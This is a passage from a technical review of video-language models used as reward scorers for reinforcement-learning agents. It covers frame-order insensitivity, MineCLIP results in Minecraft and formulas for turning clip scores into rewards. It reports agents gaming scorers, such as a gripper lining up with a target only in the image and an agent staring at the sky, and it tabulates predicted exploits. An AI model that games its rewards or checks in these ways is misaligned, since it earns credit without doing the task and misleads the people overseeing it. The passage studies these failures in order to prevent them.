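| CLIP-ViP, retrained | 89.3 | 56.9 | 89.3 | 66.0 |
| Singularity, retrained | 83.8 | 58.9 | 82.4 | 68.8 |
| People | 92.0 | 78.0 | 96.0 | 90.0 |

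The same models did much better when the false caption had the wrong object, so unfamiliar videos can't fully explain the scores in the first three rows. Singularity's four-frame design, which found the right action so often in the test by Lei and colleagues, scores at chance here. For that test, it had first trained on 169,000 videos from Something-Something v2. So the design can learn movement, but general pre-training didn't teach it.

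For the retrained rows, Wang and colleagues attached a small module to each model and trained it with opposite verbs and reversed videos as negatives. The module helped less when trained with the ordinary contrastive loss. InternVideo averaged 67.7% with that loss, compared with 85.9% with the added negatives.

All three retrained models score above 80% on the verb test, but only InternVideo gets near human accuracy on reversed videos, and the other two still do poorly. One possible reason is that a model can pass part of the verb test by learning which sentences sound odd, such as one about a book rising. The reversal test is more relevant to a clip scorer because it keeps the sentence fixed and changes the video, as happens when an agent acts under a fixed prompt.

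### Newer models

The vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 are much larger and answer in words, yet shuffling the frames often has little effect on their performance. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision kept more than 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks after shuffling. In *RiskCueBench*, shuffling or reversing the frames lowered performance by only 1 to 3%. On a set of emotional facial expressions in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), Qwen3-VL's score rose slightly after shuffling, from 0.5511 to 0.5538. Video models without a language component did much worse on shuffled clips in the same study, so the frame order did contain usable information.

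A small loss can also mean that the question was easy. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) separates these cases by giving models blank frames, one repeated frame, shuffled frames or the full video. On the benchmark TempCompass, scores were about 20 points higher with the full video than with a single frame. Shuffling lowered Qwen3-VL's score by 37 points on questions about changing attributes, such as a background that turns from pink to blue, and by 30 points on questions about the order of events. The score fell by 12 points on the direction of movement and by only about 1 point on speed and on which action takes place.

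So current models do use order for some questions, and the unqualified claim that they treat videos as bags of frames is too strong. Although the result for actions looks worrying for rewards, because most reward prompts name an action, these questions are too easy to show whether a model could tell a finished task from an unfinished one in the same scene. Rahman's models answered about half of them correctly from blank frames, where chance was 29%. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) also includes a condition without frames, to measure what a model gets from the text alone.

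Rahman also found that models tend to describe events in their usual direction. Six of seven models, when wrong about a reversed video, gave the answer for the forward video 59 to 75% of the time, compared with about 37% for random errors. A scorer with the same bias might give an agent credit for a movement while the agent is undoing it. The bias may matter less for drawers, which people close as often as they open.

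Further training can reduce the problem. *ORDO* (2026) trained two models on tasks that depend on frame order and tested them on TOMATO, a motion benchmark. Shuffling or reversing the frames lowered the original models' accuracy by about 9 points and the retrained models' by 24 to 30, so the retrained models relied much more on order. The test also includes 457 questions whose correct answer changes when the video is reversed, for example from "accelerating" to "decelerating". On the reversed videos, the original models gave the new correct answer 19.9% and 25.8% of the time, while the retrained models did so only about half the time (54.5% and 47.3%).

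Anyone could run a similar test before using a clip scorer as a reward. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) assembles 1,300 pairs of forward and reversed videos, including pouring, walking, and opening and closing things. As with the drawer, the useful measurement would be how far the score falls when the video is reversed.

### Video models that stop watching

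Two recent studies describe this weakness as reward hacking by the video model itself. *Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* treats a model that learns to caption videos as an agent whose reward is the likelihood of the correct caption. If a few frames are enough to predict the caption, the model can earn this reward while ignoring the rest. The paper calls this "temporal hacking".

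To find the captions that permit it, the paper compares the model's average loss per word, $\ell$, with one random frame and with the full video:

$$\text{temporal perplexity} = \ell(\text{one frame}) - \ell(\text{full video})$$

If the loss is 2.0 with one frame and 1.5 with all frames, the score is 0.5, and the caption depends on more than the one frame. If the two losses are equal, the score is 0. Models did better on video benchmarks after training on captions with high scores, and their attention spread over more frames. More data with low scores brought no improvement. The proposed remedy is to track people and objects through the video and train the model to report where they are and what they do in each frame. This encourages the model to use all the frames, but nobody in the study optimised an agent against it, so the "unhackable" claim doesn't extend to rewards for agents.

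Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B by reinforcement learning to answer multiple-choice questions about videos, and measured during training how many answers stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. From the start, about three quarters of the answers did not depend on frame order. The share stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 until about step 16, then rose to 0.91 within a few steps. A second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same curve.

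Xu then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever an answer was correct and stayed the same after shuffling. The share of unchanged answers settled at 0.67 with a penalty of 1 and at 0.48 with a penalty of 2. Accuracy also fell, from 0.82 to 0.61 and 0.55 respectively. Xu interprets this as the penalty removing correct answers that the model had reached without watching. But the penalty may instead have taught the model to answer some questions wrongly. A correct answer in the right format earns 1, so with a penalty of 1 it earns nothing if shuffling doesn't change it, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The model therefore gains by answering wrongly on any question that doesn't depend on order.

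The timing result is less affected by this. The same penalty lowered the share to 0.60 when it began before the rise, but left the share between 0.78 and 0.88 when it began afterwards. These results all come from one model and one author.

Both studies train the video model itself, and neither tests an agent acting against a fixed scorer, so their relevance to agents is indirect. They describe how a scorer could become insensitive to temporal order before it scores any agent, and Xu's curves suggest that reinforcement learning on correct answers alone can worsen that insensitivity.

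### Scene and viewpoint

An encoder could read temporal order perfectly and still base most of its score on the wrong cues. Buch and colleagues recall that action-recognition models could identify diving from the presence of a pool. Objects that usually appear with an action can mislead a model in the same way. In an example from Wang and colleagues, InternVideo identifies an object as a book rather than a cellphone with high confidence, but has difficulty distinguishing whether it is falling. If a scorer behaves like this, an agent could collect much of the reward by bringing the right objects into view. Adding frames would not help, because the objects appear in all of them.

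Viewpoint is a separate problem, because here the information is missing from the image. A simple camera model maps a point at sideways position $X$, height $Y$ and distance $Z$ to the image position

$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad y = f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length. If all three coordinates shrink by the same factor, $x$ and $y$ stay the same. A target at $(0.20, 0.10, 1.00)$ metres and a gripper at $(0.16, 0.08, 0.80)$ therefore appear at the same spot, although they are about 20 centimetres apart.

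A clip from a fixed camera has this depth ambiguity in every frame. Changes between frames may give some hints, since the gripper looks 25% larger at 0.8 metres than at 1 metre, and shadows move with it. But the encoder must use those hints, and an agent that holds still produces identical frames. A moving camera gives better information about depth because nearby things shift more in the image than distant ones, but the agent usually controls whether a first-person camera moves.

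Three students at Stanford University saw an agent exploit this in a 2025 course project. They used FetchReach, a simulated task in which a robot arm must move its gripper to a red target, and took the reward from Gemma-3, an open vision-language model. Their prompt asked the model to rate one image, so this was a single-frame reward. After training, more than 80% of the gripper's final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight. The gripper looked close to the target but was often well in front of it or behind it, and only 7% of attempts succeeded. When the students used two camera positions across the training environments, 41% of attempts succeeded.

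It is a student project on one task with few training runs, and the prompt may partly explain the result. The model was told to estimate the distance in pixels, and that a target it couldn't see must be hidden behind the gripper and was therefore probably close. A model that followed these instructions exactly would have rewarded the same behaviour. Still, a scorer that read 16 frames from the same camera could easily make the same mistake. OpenAI described a similar case in 2017, in which people judged short video clips of a simulated gripper. The gripper learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

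### Which exploits to expect

The table lists the exploit that each weakness would permit. The entries are predictions about clip scorers, because none of the encoder tests above involved a trained agent. The Stanford students observed the exploit in the last row, but with single frames.

| Weakness of the encoder | Predicted exploit | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and background make up most of the score | Bring the named objects into view and stay there | Static |
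| One good frame is enough for a high clip score | Hold the best pose, or return to it often enough to keep it in the window | Static or motion |
| The order of frames hardly matters | Do the task, undo it and start again | Motion |
| Opposite verbs get similar scores | Perform the opposite movement if it is easier, such as pushing instead of pulling | Motion |
| The encoder assumes that events run in their usual direction | Collect reward while undoing the task | Motion |
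| The encoder reads only a few widely spaced frames | Skip the steps that would fall between them | Static or motion |
| A fixed camera loses depth | Line up with the target in the image without reaching it | Static |

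## MineCLIP agents in Minecraft

MineCLIP lets us compare some of these predictions with what trained agents did. Fan and colleagues built one version that ignores frame order and one that can use it. They trained agents with rewards from each in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world of blocks, gather materials, keep animals and fight monsters. The agent plays in first person, so it controls the camera and therefore what appears in the clips used to compute its reward.

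### From YouTube narration to a reward

People who film themselves playing Minecraft usually talk while they play. Fan and colleagues collected over 730,000 such videos from YouTube, searched the transcripts for the names of things in the game, and cut a clip of 8 to 16 seconds around a random moment in each passage they kept. They trained MineCLIP on 640,000 of these clips, each paired with its transcript passage. The words may not describe what is on screen, since a player can mention a chicken while looking at something else.

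MineCLIP first runs an image encoder on each of 16 frames from a clip. This encoder is a copy of CLIP's, with only the last two layers changed by training. An aggregator then combines the 16 embeddings into one. The first version of the aggregator averages them. The second is a small transformer with two attention layers, which let each frame's embedding depend on the other frames and can take their order into account. Two adapter layers adjust the result. A text encoder, also adapted from CLIP, embeds the goal, such as "shear a sheep", and several negative texts, such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The output is the probability that the clip matches the goal rather than one of the negatives, and the reward is calculated from that probability.

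The choice of negative texts affects what earns a reward. Suppose the scorer compares four texts, two about cows and two about sheep, and recognises only the animal. An agent looking at a cow then gets a probability of 0.5 for "milk a cow", twice the 0.25 of a random guess, before it has done anything to the cow.

The clips also differ between training and play. In training, the 16 frames are spread evenly over 8 to 16 seconds, about half a second to a second apart. During play, the window holds the agent's latest 16 frames, which cover only 0.8 seconds if the agent acts at Minecraft's normal rate of 20 steps per second. A cow hardly moves in that time, so even a scorer that had learned to use frame order from the YouTube clips would have little change between frames to detect.

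The agent's training alternates between PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and self-imitation. In self-imitation, the program stores the agent's successful episodes, along with others whose total reward was unusually high, and trains the agent to copy them. This speeds up learning, but the agent can also learn to copy an exploit it finds.

### Averaging against attention

Fan and colleagues chose twelve tasks in three groups (animals, combat and creative) and trained one agent for each group. In the eight animal and combat tasks, which they call programmatic, the simulator can check success, and the agent gets a success bonus on top of the MineCLIP reward. The simulator can't check success in the four creative tasks, so MineCLIP is the only source of reward. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each. The last two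 columns show agents trained on a hand-written reward and on the success bonus alone.

| Task | Attention | Averaging | Hand-written | Bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk Cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt Cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Shear Sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt Sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
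| Combat Spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 ± 33.8 |
| Combat Zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 ± 12.4 |
| Combat Pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Combat Enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Find Nether Portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 89.8 ± 5.7 | none | none |
| Find Ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 54.3 ± 40.7 | none | none |
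| Dig Hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 88.1 ± 13.3 | none | none |
| Lay Carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | none | none |

Comparing the attention and averaging versions of MineCLIP is the closest thing to a controlled test of frame order in Minecraft, because both use the same training data and image encoder. The attention version does far better on the animal tasks. Results on the combat tasks are mixed, and on the creative tasks the averaging version does as well or better.

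Attention layers could help an agent hunt a cow for reasons unrelated to frame order, so the result doesn't establish that the task requires a scorer that uses frame order. These layers add trainable parameters, and they can give one informative frame more weight than the other fifteen, which would help even if the frames were shuffled. Isolating the effect of order would require shuffling the frames and retraining the attention version. The zero on Hunt Cow also isn't specific to averaging, since the attention version fell to 0.0% on that task when only the reward formula changed.

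### What three runs can show

Three runs per version is a very small sample. Even if the choice of version made no difference, all three runs of one version would beat all three runs of the other one time in ten. If the spreads in the table are standard deviations, the runs separate this way on Hunt Cow, where attention wins, and on Combat Zombie, where averaging wins. The gap on Hunt Cow is so wide that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap on Combat Zombie is smaller, but it is hard to accept the Hunt Cow result as evidence about frame order and ignore this one.

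Some of the averages hide large differences between runs. On Find Ocean, the attention agents have a mean of 33.4 and a spread of 45.6. With three runs, these numbers are only possible if one run succeeded in at least 85% of episodes and the other two in at most 15%, so it would be misleading to say that the agent finds the ocean a third of the time. The hand-written reward has equally large spreads on the animal tasks, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the learner rather than the scorer.

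The rows are also not independent, because the four tasks in each group share one agent. If that agent learns badly, it can fail at all four. This leaves only three independent comparisons, with one clear win for attention.

Fan and colleagues run a paired t-test over the eight programmatic tasks to compare the attention version with the hand-written reward. They get a p-value of 0.40 and conclude that the two are comparable. But with eight tasks, the test could easily miss a real difference, and on Shear Sheep the attention version scores 12.1 against 52.3 for the hand-written reward. Over all twelve tasks, the attention version leads the averaging version by a mean of about 7 points, and the same test gives a p-value of around 0.5.

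### Why the CLIP baseline doesn't settle it

Agents trained with the original CLIP scored 0.0% on all eight programmatic tasks. This failure can't be attributed to single frames alone, because the original CLIP had also never trained on Minecraft's blocky images. Fan and colleagues suspect that this difference in appearance explains the failure, because it made CLIP's signals misleading and worse than no extra reward. On Combat Spider, for instance, agents trained with only the success bonus scored 47.8%.

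The averaging version helps separate the two explanations because, apart from its adapter layers and the effect of dividing by length, it works much like a frame scorer trained on Minecraft. It reached 60.1% on Combat Spider and 72.3% on Combat Zombie. On Dig Hole and Lay Carpet, where CLIP again got 0.0%, it reached 88.1% and 98.8%. So for these tasks, training on the game probably accounts for most of the gain over CLIP, and reading the order of frames for little of it.

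### MineCLIP as its own judge

The success rates on the four creative tasks also come from MineCLIP. The attention version scores every step of an episode, and the episode counts as a success if the average score exceeds a threshold. This is circular for agents trained on that same version, because any exploit they had found would raise their scores and could count as success. The problem is slightly smaller for agents trained on the averaging version, but the two versions share their training data and most of their design, so they probably share many errors.

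Fan and colleagues checked MineCLIP's success labels against human judgments. For each of four tasks, human judges put together 100 successful and 100 failed episodes. MineCLIP's labels agreed with theirs almost perfectly, with F1 scores between 97.4 and the maximum of 100. F1 combines the share of episodes labelled successful that really were with the share of real successes that were labelled successful. The averaging version did at least as well as the attention version on all four tasks, which suggests that these successes can be recognised without knowing the order of the frames.

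This shows that MineCLIP can sort ordinary successes from ordinary failures. But training reinforces any behaviour that scores high, including unusual behaviour that the 200 recordings may not contain. An agent that stares at a portal from a distance, as some of Fan and colleagues' agents did under one reward formula, could well get a high average score without going through it. To find out whether this happens, somebody would have to watch and label episodes from the trained agents, as Rocamonde and colleagues did with their humanoid.

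MineCLIP's agreement with human labels drops on harder tasks, even when no agent is optimising against the model. Fan and colleagues labelled 50 YouTube clips for each of five more activities. The attention version reached an F1 of 95.9 for "ride a minecart", but for "build a house" it reached 63.7 and the averaging version 37.4.

### Jerky cameras

Early in training, an agent picks its actions almost at random. In this setup, a single action can turn the view by as much as 60 degrees, so the video jumps about as human gameplay rarely does. Fan and colleagues report that this made the reward signal considerably worse because MineCLIP had learned from smooth videos.

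Scoring clips creates a problem here when the video is jerky, because the sequence can look strange even if each frame looks normal. A single-frame scorer wouldn't be affected, at least as long as the agent stops to look in the right direction. The jitter isn't an exploit, since the agent gains nothing from it, but it makes good behaviour harder to find.

Their remedy is an extra loss that discourages sudden changes in what the agent is likely to do. With $\pi_t$ for the agent's probabilities over actions at time $t$ and a window of $n$ steps, it is

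$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \text{KL}\left(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{t-n+i}\right)$$

The term KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same. With $n = 3$, the value that Fan and colleagues used, the loss compares the current probabilities with those at the previous two steps. It does not penalize an agent that keeps turning steadily to the left or one that stands still. The paper gives no success rates without the smoothing loss, so it is hard to know how much the loss helped. Another team got good results on several of the same tasks without it.

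### The chicken hunter that watched the sky

In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) trained new agents on the released MineCLIP model, which has attention layers. They found that it gives a similarly high reward whenever the target is in view. This was good enough for milking a cow, where agents succeeded 84.1% of the time. Hunting is harder because the animal runs away after the first blow and the agent has to chase it.

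Jiang and colleagues note that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already observed the same weakness in *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*. According to the earlier paper, the MineCLIP reward doesn't rise consistently as an agent approaches its target, so an agent that sees a distant cow gets little guidance on whether to walk towards it.

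The agent that had to hunt a chicken tended to keep looking at the sky, and it succeeded in 0.0% of episodes in all four runs. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the sky earns a high reward, which they attribute to transcripts that don't match their videos. They don't report the scores of the sky clips, though these would have been easy to check. If they are right, the agent learned a static exploit even though the scorer used 16 frames and attention over time. The extra frames didn't prevent this because they all showed sky.

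The agent exploited the reward by watching the sky, but killing a chicken would have earned it more. Jiang and colleagues gave a reward of 100 for a kill and multiplied the MineCLIP reward by 0.1, capping it at 0.1 per step. Watching the sky for a whole 500-step episode would earn at most 50. With their discount factor of 0.99, that is worth about 10 at the start of the episode, less than any kill within the first 200 steps. The agent presumably kept watching the sky because the MineCLIP reward never led it to kill a chicken. An agent that explored better might have escaped this exploit without any change to the MineCLIP reward.

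### Teaching the scorer that closer is better

To repair the reward, Jiang and colleagues first cleaned the data. They transcribed the audio again, cut the clips at scene changes, and kept the better half of 1.28 million pairs, favoring clips in which the object named in the text filled much of the frame. They then trained a new scorer, CLIP4MC, whose score also depended on the object's size in the frame. They reasoned that an agent usually has to get close to a target before acting on it, so a larger target suggests more progress.

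At first they gave clips with small targets less weight in training. This didn't work, because the model still learned to separate matching pairs from mismatched ones, only more slowly. They then made some of the labels wrong on purpose. For a clip in which the target covers a share $s$ of the image, the program swaps the clip with an unrelated one with probability

$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5 \cdot \max\left(1 - \frac{s}{0.02},\; 0\right)$$

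A target that covers at least 2% of the image keeps its label. At 1%, the program swaps the clip a quarter of the time, and this probability approaches one half as the target gets smaller. The model learns to give lower scores to clips with small targets, so its score rises as the agent approaches the target. Limiting the probability to one half keeps the swaps from destroying the model's ability to match clips with words.

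The table gives success rates in percent with standard errors over four runs. The middle column shows results for MineCLIP's design with the cleaned data but without label swapping.

| Task | Released MineCLIP | Cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 ± 11.1 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 39.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 ± 16.7 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 45.9 ± 7.2 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 30.6 ± 8.4 |
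| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 26.1 ± 3.5 |

For the chicken alone, the increase from 15.3 to 26.1 is about as large as its standard error, so it could be noise. But label swapping does better on all four hunts, which makes a real benefit more likely. On milking and shearing, the three scorers differ by only a few points.

To check that the scorer had learned what they intended, Jiang and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps of a cow hunt and compared the reward with the cow's size on screen. The correlation was 0.81 for CLIP4MC and 0.62 for the released MineCLIP. The size estimate came from a modified MineCLIP encoder, so the measurement isn't fully independent.

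A single frame is enough to show how large a cow appears, so the improvement in hunting doesn't come from recognizing movement better, and a single-frame scorer with the same training might have gained as much. Rewarding apparent size could also allow a new static exploit, in which the agent walks up to the animal and stays there. Jiang and colleagues don't report one, perhaps because their bonus for a kill was so large.

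The size cue can't help with "dig a hole", because there is nothing to measure until the hole exists. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents for this task and compared them by their average score from the released MineCLIP. The agent trained on that score did best, but that would be expected even if it didn't dig better holes.

The filter for large targets gave better results in hunting a cow, but slightly worse results in retrieval, than filtering only for the match between whole clips and words. Choosing a reward model by its retrieval score could therefore result in a worse reward.

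### MineCLIP in later work

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, says that MineCLIP's reward function "excels at capturing correct behaviour" on many tasks and gives "Combat zombie" as an example. This example is odd because the attention version reached only 47.3% on that task and the averaging version did better. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) uses the MineCLIP encoder only to extract features from Minecraft frames.

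*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable results, using the attention version as a baseline. The next table compares the average success rates, in percent, of the three teams that trained agents on that version.

| Task | Fan and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat a spider | 80.5 | 82.7 | 11 |
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 84.1 | 31 |
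| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 73.2 | 20 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 11.6 | 9 |

Success seems to depend as much on the training setup as on the scorer. Jiang and colleagues used longer prompts and left out self-imitation. Chen and colleagues also left out self-imitation, and they rewarded the agent with the scorer's raw output for the goal instead of a probability against negative texts. They note that their numbers aren't comparable with the original ones, and they tested each checkpoint on only five episodes per run.

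In this study's setup, agents trained with a single-frame CLIP reward did better than the MineCLIP agents on three of the four tasks, scoring 59%, 37% and 40%. They did worse on the cow hunt, scoring 2%. Fan and colleagues found the reverse, but the CLIP model here was larger than MineCLIP, and each result rests on three runs. The results still show that reading 16 frames and training on Minecraft don't guarantee a better reward than an ordinary image model provides.

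Chen and colleagues also tested whether each scorer could identify which of two images was closer to the goal. MineCLIP was right for 39 to 56% of the pairs, and guessing would give 50%. They take this as a sign that MineCLIP models change over time poorly, but pairs of still images are a strange test for a model that scores video clips, because they contain no movement.

Their own system uses still images instead of clips because they considered video models too unreliable for complex scenes. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general vision-language model, compare pairs of images, then trained two smaller reward models on its answers. The absolute model rates one image. The relative model compares the current image with an earlier one, 16 steps back in the main experiments, and outputs 1 for progress, −1 for a setback and 0 for uncertain cases. The agent's reward is the average of the two models'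 outputs. Success rates, in the order of the table, were 85%, 95%, 70% and 52%. Because Gemini is far more capable than MineCLIP, these results don't show that pairs of images are better than clips.

A small experiment in the same paper tells us more about time. In RingWorld, an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. Agents with the absolute reward fail, as expected from the arithmetic for frame scorers. Those with the relative reward learn the task, because comparing two images in the right order is enough to determine the direction of movement.

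*FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) brings time into the reward differently. Its agents, also tested in Minecraft, learn from recorded play. A model predicts how many steps separate the agent's current state from a goal state, and the agent earns more as that number falls. Wang, Yu and colleagues chose this step-based reward after finding that rewards based on similarity to the goal state often led to reward hacking. If the prediction is accurate, an agent that stands still looking at a distant cow would gain nothing further from the step-based reward, because it is still the same number of steps from the goal.

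## Turning a clip score into a reward: levels, differences and thresholds

When Fan and colleagues rewarded their agents at every step with the raw probability from MineCLIP, some agents learned to stare at their targets. An agent with a task such as "find a nether portal" could end up looking at the portal without moving closer or interacting with it. MineCLIP read 16 frames, but 16 views of a distant portal still match the prompt. Fan and colleagues kept MineCLIP and changed the formula that turns its output into a reward.

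### Three formulas

Let $P_t$ be the probability, at step $t$, that the latest 16 frames match the goal and not one of the other prompts. Let $N$ be the number of prompts, including the goal. The appendix of the MineCLIP paper compares three rewards:

$$\text{naive level: } r_t = P_t$$

$$\text{thresholded level: } r_t = \max\left(P_t - \tfrac{1}{N},\; 0\right)$$

$$\text{difference: } r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$$

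Random guessing would give each of the $N$ prompts a probability of $1/N$. Fan and colleagues set the reward to zero below that level because they considered such estimates too uncertain to use.

The next table shows what an agent would earn per step for holding a view, with four prompts and invented probabilities.

| View | $P$ | Naive level | Thresholded level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
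| Grass | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant portal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Portal close up | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0 |

Thresholding removes the reward for looking at grass, but the agent still gets some reward for every step it looks at the distant portal. Under the difference formula, it gets no reward while its view stays the same, and a total of 0.3 for walking up to the portal.

### An ablation on animals only

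Fan and colleagues tested all three formulas on the four animal tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Thresholded level | Naive level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk Cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 8.6 ± 1.2 | 7.6 ± 5.2 |
| Hunt Cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Shear Sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 1.8 ± 1.5 |
| Hunt Sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

On Hunt Cow, the agent succeeds most of the time or never, depending only on the formula. The four tasks share one agent, as in the comparison of attention and averaging, so this is one comparison of a few training runs per formula. Still, a gap of 83.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

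Static objects were the reason for introducing the difference formula, but the table contains none. Fan and colleagues used the formula for the four creative tasks and write that they confirmed its benefit empirically, but they give no numbers. Success rates on these tasks wouldn't show whether the formula helps either, because MineCLIP supplies both the reward and the measure of success, and could count staring at a portal as success.

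It is also puzzling that thresholding helped so much. For any view that scores above $1/N$, the two level formulas differ only by a constant. That constant can matter if success ends the episode, as a kill does in Hunt Sheep, because the agent then loses the reward it would have collected by doing nothing. With four prompts, staying at the guessing level for a very long episode gives a return of about 25 under the naive formula and zero under the thresholded one. But staring at the sheep still earns reward under both formulas, so the constant can't be the whole explanation.

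Self-imitation may have made things worse. Under the naive formula, a long, idle episode can build up a high enough total for the program to store the episode, so the agent may have copied idleness. The ablation doesn't test this guess.

It is easier to imagine why the difference formula fails on animals, though Fan and colleagues don't explain it. If a cow wanders out of the frame, the agent gets a negative reward for something it didn't do, and if another cow wanders in, the agent gets a positive one. A level reward has this problem too, but it then keeps rewarding the agent for as long as it follows the cow, which makes a lucky hit more likely. A static exploit is also harder to keep up when the target moves.

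The reward per step may also have been too small to learn from. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 frames, so the score probably changes gradually. A rise of 0.7 spread over 16 steps gives about 0.04 per step, which random errors of that size in the scorer's output would easily hide. The errors mostly cancel over a longer stretch, but the learner then has to work out which of many actions caused the rise.

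### What discounting does to a difference

The agents in all three task groups used a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, so each further step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%. Suppose an agent starts at $P = 0$, reaches 0.8 on its first step and holds it for 100 steps. As a level reward this is worth

$$0.8 \cdot \frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 50.7$$

As a difference reward it is worth 0.8, all of it from the first step.

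That looks like the end of the static exploit. But discounting opens a gap, because a later loss counts less than an earlier gain. If the agent raises $P$ by 0.7 and lowers it again 16 steps later, it is back where it started and has still gained

$$0.7 - 0.7 \cdot 0.99^{16} \approx 0.10$$

An agent that repeats this every 32 steps forever collects about 0.38 in total. That is more than it would earn by doing nothing, but less than the 0.7 it would earn by raising the score once and keeping it there.

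This ranking is no accident. Write $L$ for the discounted total of the naive level reward over $T$ steps, and $D$ for the discounted total of the difference reward. Rearranging the sum gives

$$D = (1-\gamma)\,L \;+\; \gamma^{T} P_T \;-\; P_0$$

The last term depends only on the start, so the agent can't change it. The middle term depends on the final score, which has a weight of 0.007 in a 500-step episode. The remaining term is $L$ divided by 100. In a long episode of fixed length, a perfect learner would therefore behave almost the same under the difference reward as under the naive level reward. If a distant view of the portal scores higher than anything else the agent can film, staring at it is the best plan under both formulas. Endlessly opening and closing the drawer is also the best plan again if it was the best under a level reward and the episode is long enough.

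The difference formula may still help real, imperfect learners by rewarding an approach as it happens. It also changes two things even in theory.

The level and difference rewards create different incentives when success ends the episode. Suppose an agent looks at its target from the first step, with $P = 0.8$, and can either stare for all 500 steps or finish the task at step 50. Under the naive level reward, staring is worth 79.5 and finishing is worth 31.6, so the designer would need a success bonus of about 78 to make finishing worthwhile. Under the difference reward, both are worth 0.8, so any positive bonus is enough.

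The other is the size of the clip reward compared with everything else the agent earns. Dividing the score by 100 makes it less likely to outweigh a success bonus, but other terms can then outweigh it more easily. Fan and colleagues add a small incentive to keep actions varied, with a weight of 0.005 to 0.01. Unless the program rescales rewards, this incentive might have had much more effect alongside a difference reward, which is another possible reason for the zeros on the hunting tasks.

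By this arithmetic, the difference formula is most useful when there is a separate success reward to protect. Fan and colleagues used it on the creative tasks, which had no such reward, so in theory it was least useful there.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The gap that discounting opens has a known fix. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing which policy is best. Their answer is a reward based on a potential, a function $\Phi$ that gives every state a number. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. With the clip score as the potential, this becomes

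$$F_t = \gamma P_t - P_{t-1}$$

The only change from the difference reward is the factor $\gamma$. At $P = 0.8$, it lowers the reward by 0.008 for each step the agent holds the score, which is just enough to cancel the benefit of delaying the loss.

| Behaviour, starting from $P = 0$ | Naive level | Difference | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 0.8 for 100 steps | 50.7 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Raise $P$ by 0.7, lower it 16 steps later | 10.4 | 0.10 | 0 |

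The shaping rewards add up to $\gamma^T P_T - P_0$, whatever the agent does in between. The 0.29 in the table remains because the sum stops while the score is still high, and it shrinks to zero if the episode continues. If episodes end at different times, the designer should set the potential to zero at the end of each one. Otherwise, the agent gains by finishing in front of a high-scoring view.

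Adding this reward to a task reward shifts the total reward of every behaviour from the same start by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the task reward, except multiplying it by a positive factor, can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless one assumes more about that environment.

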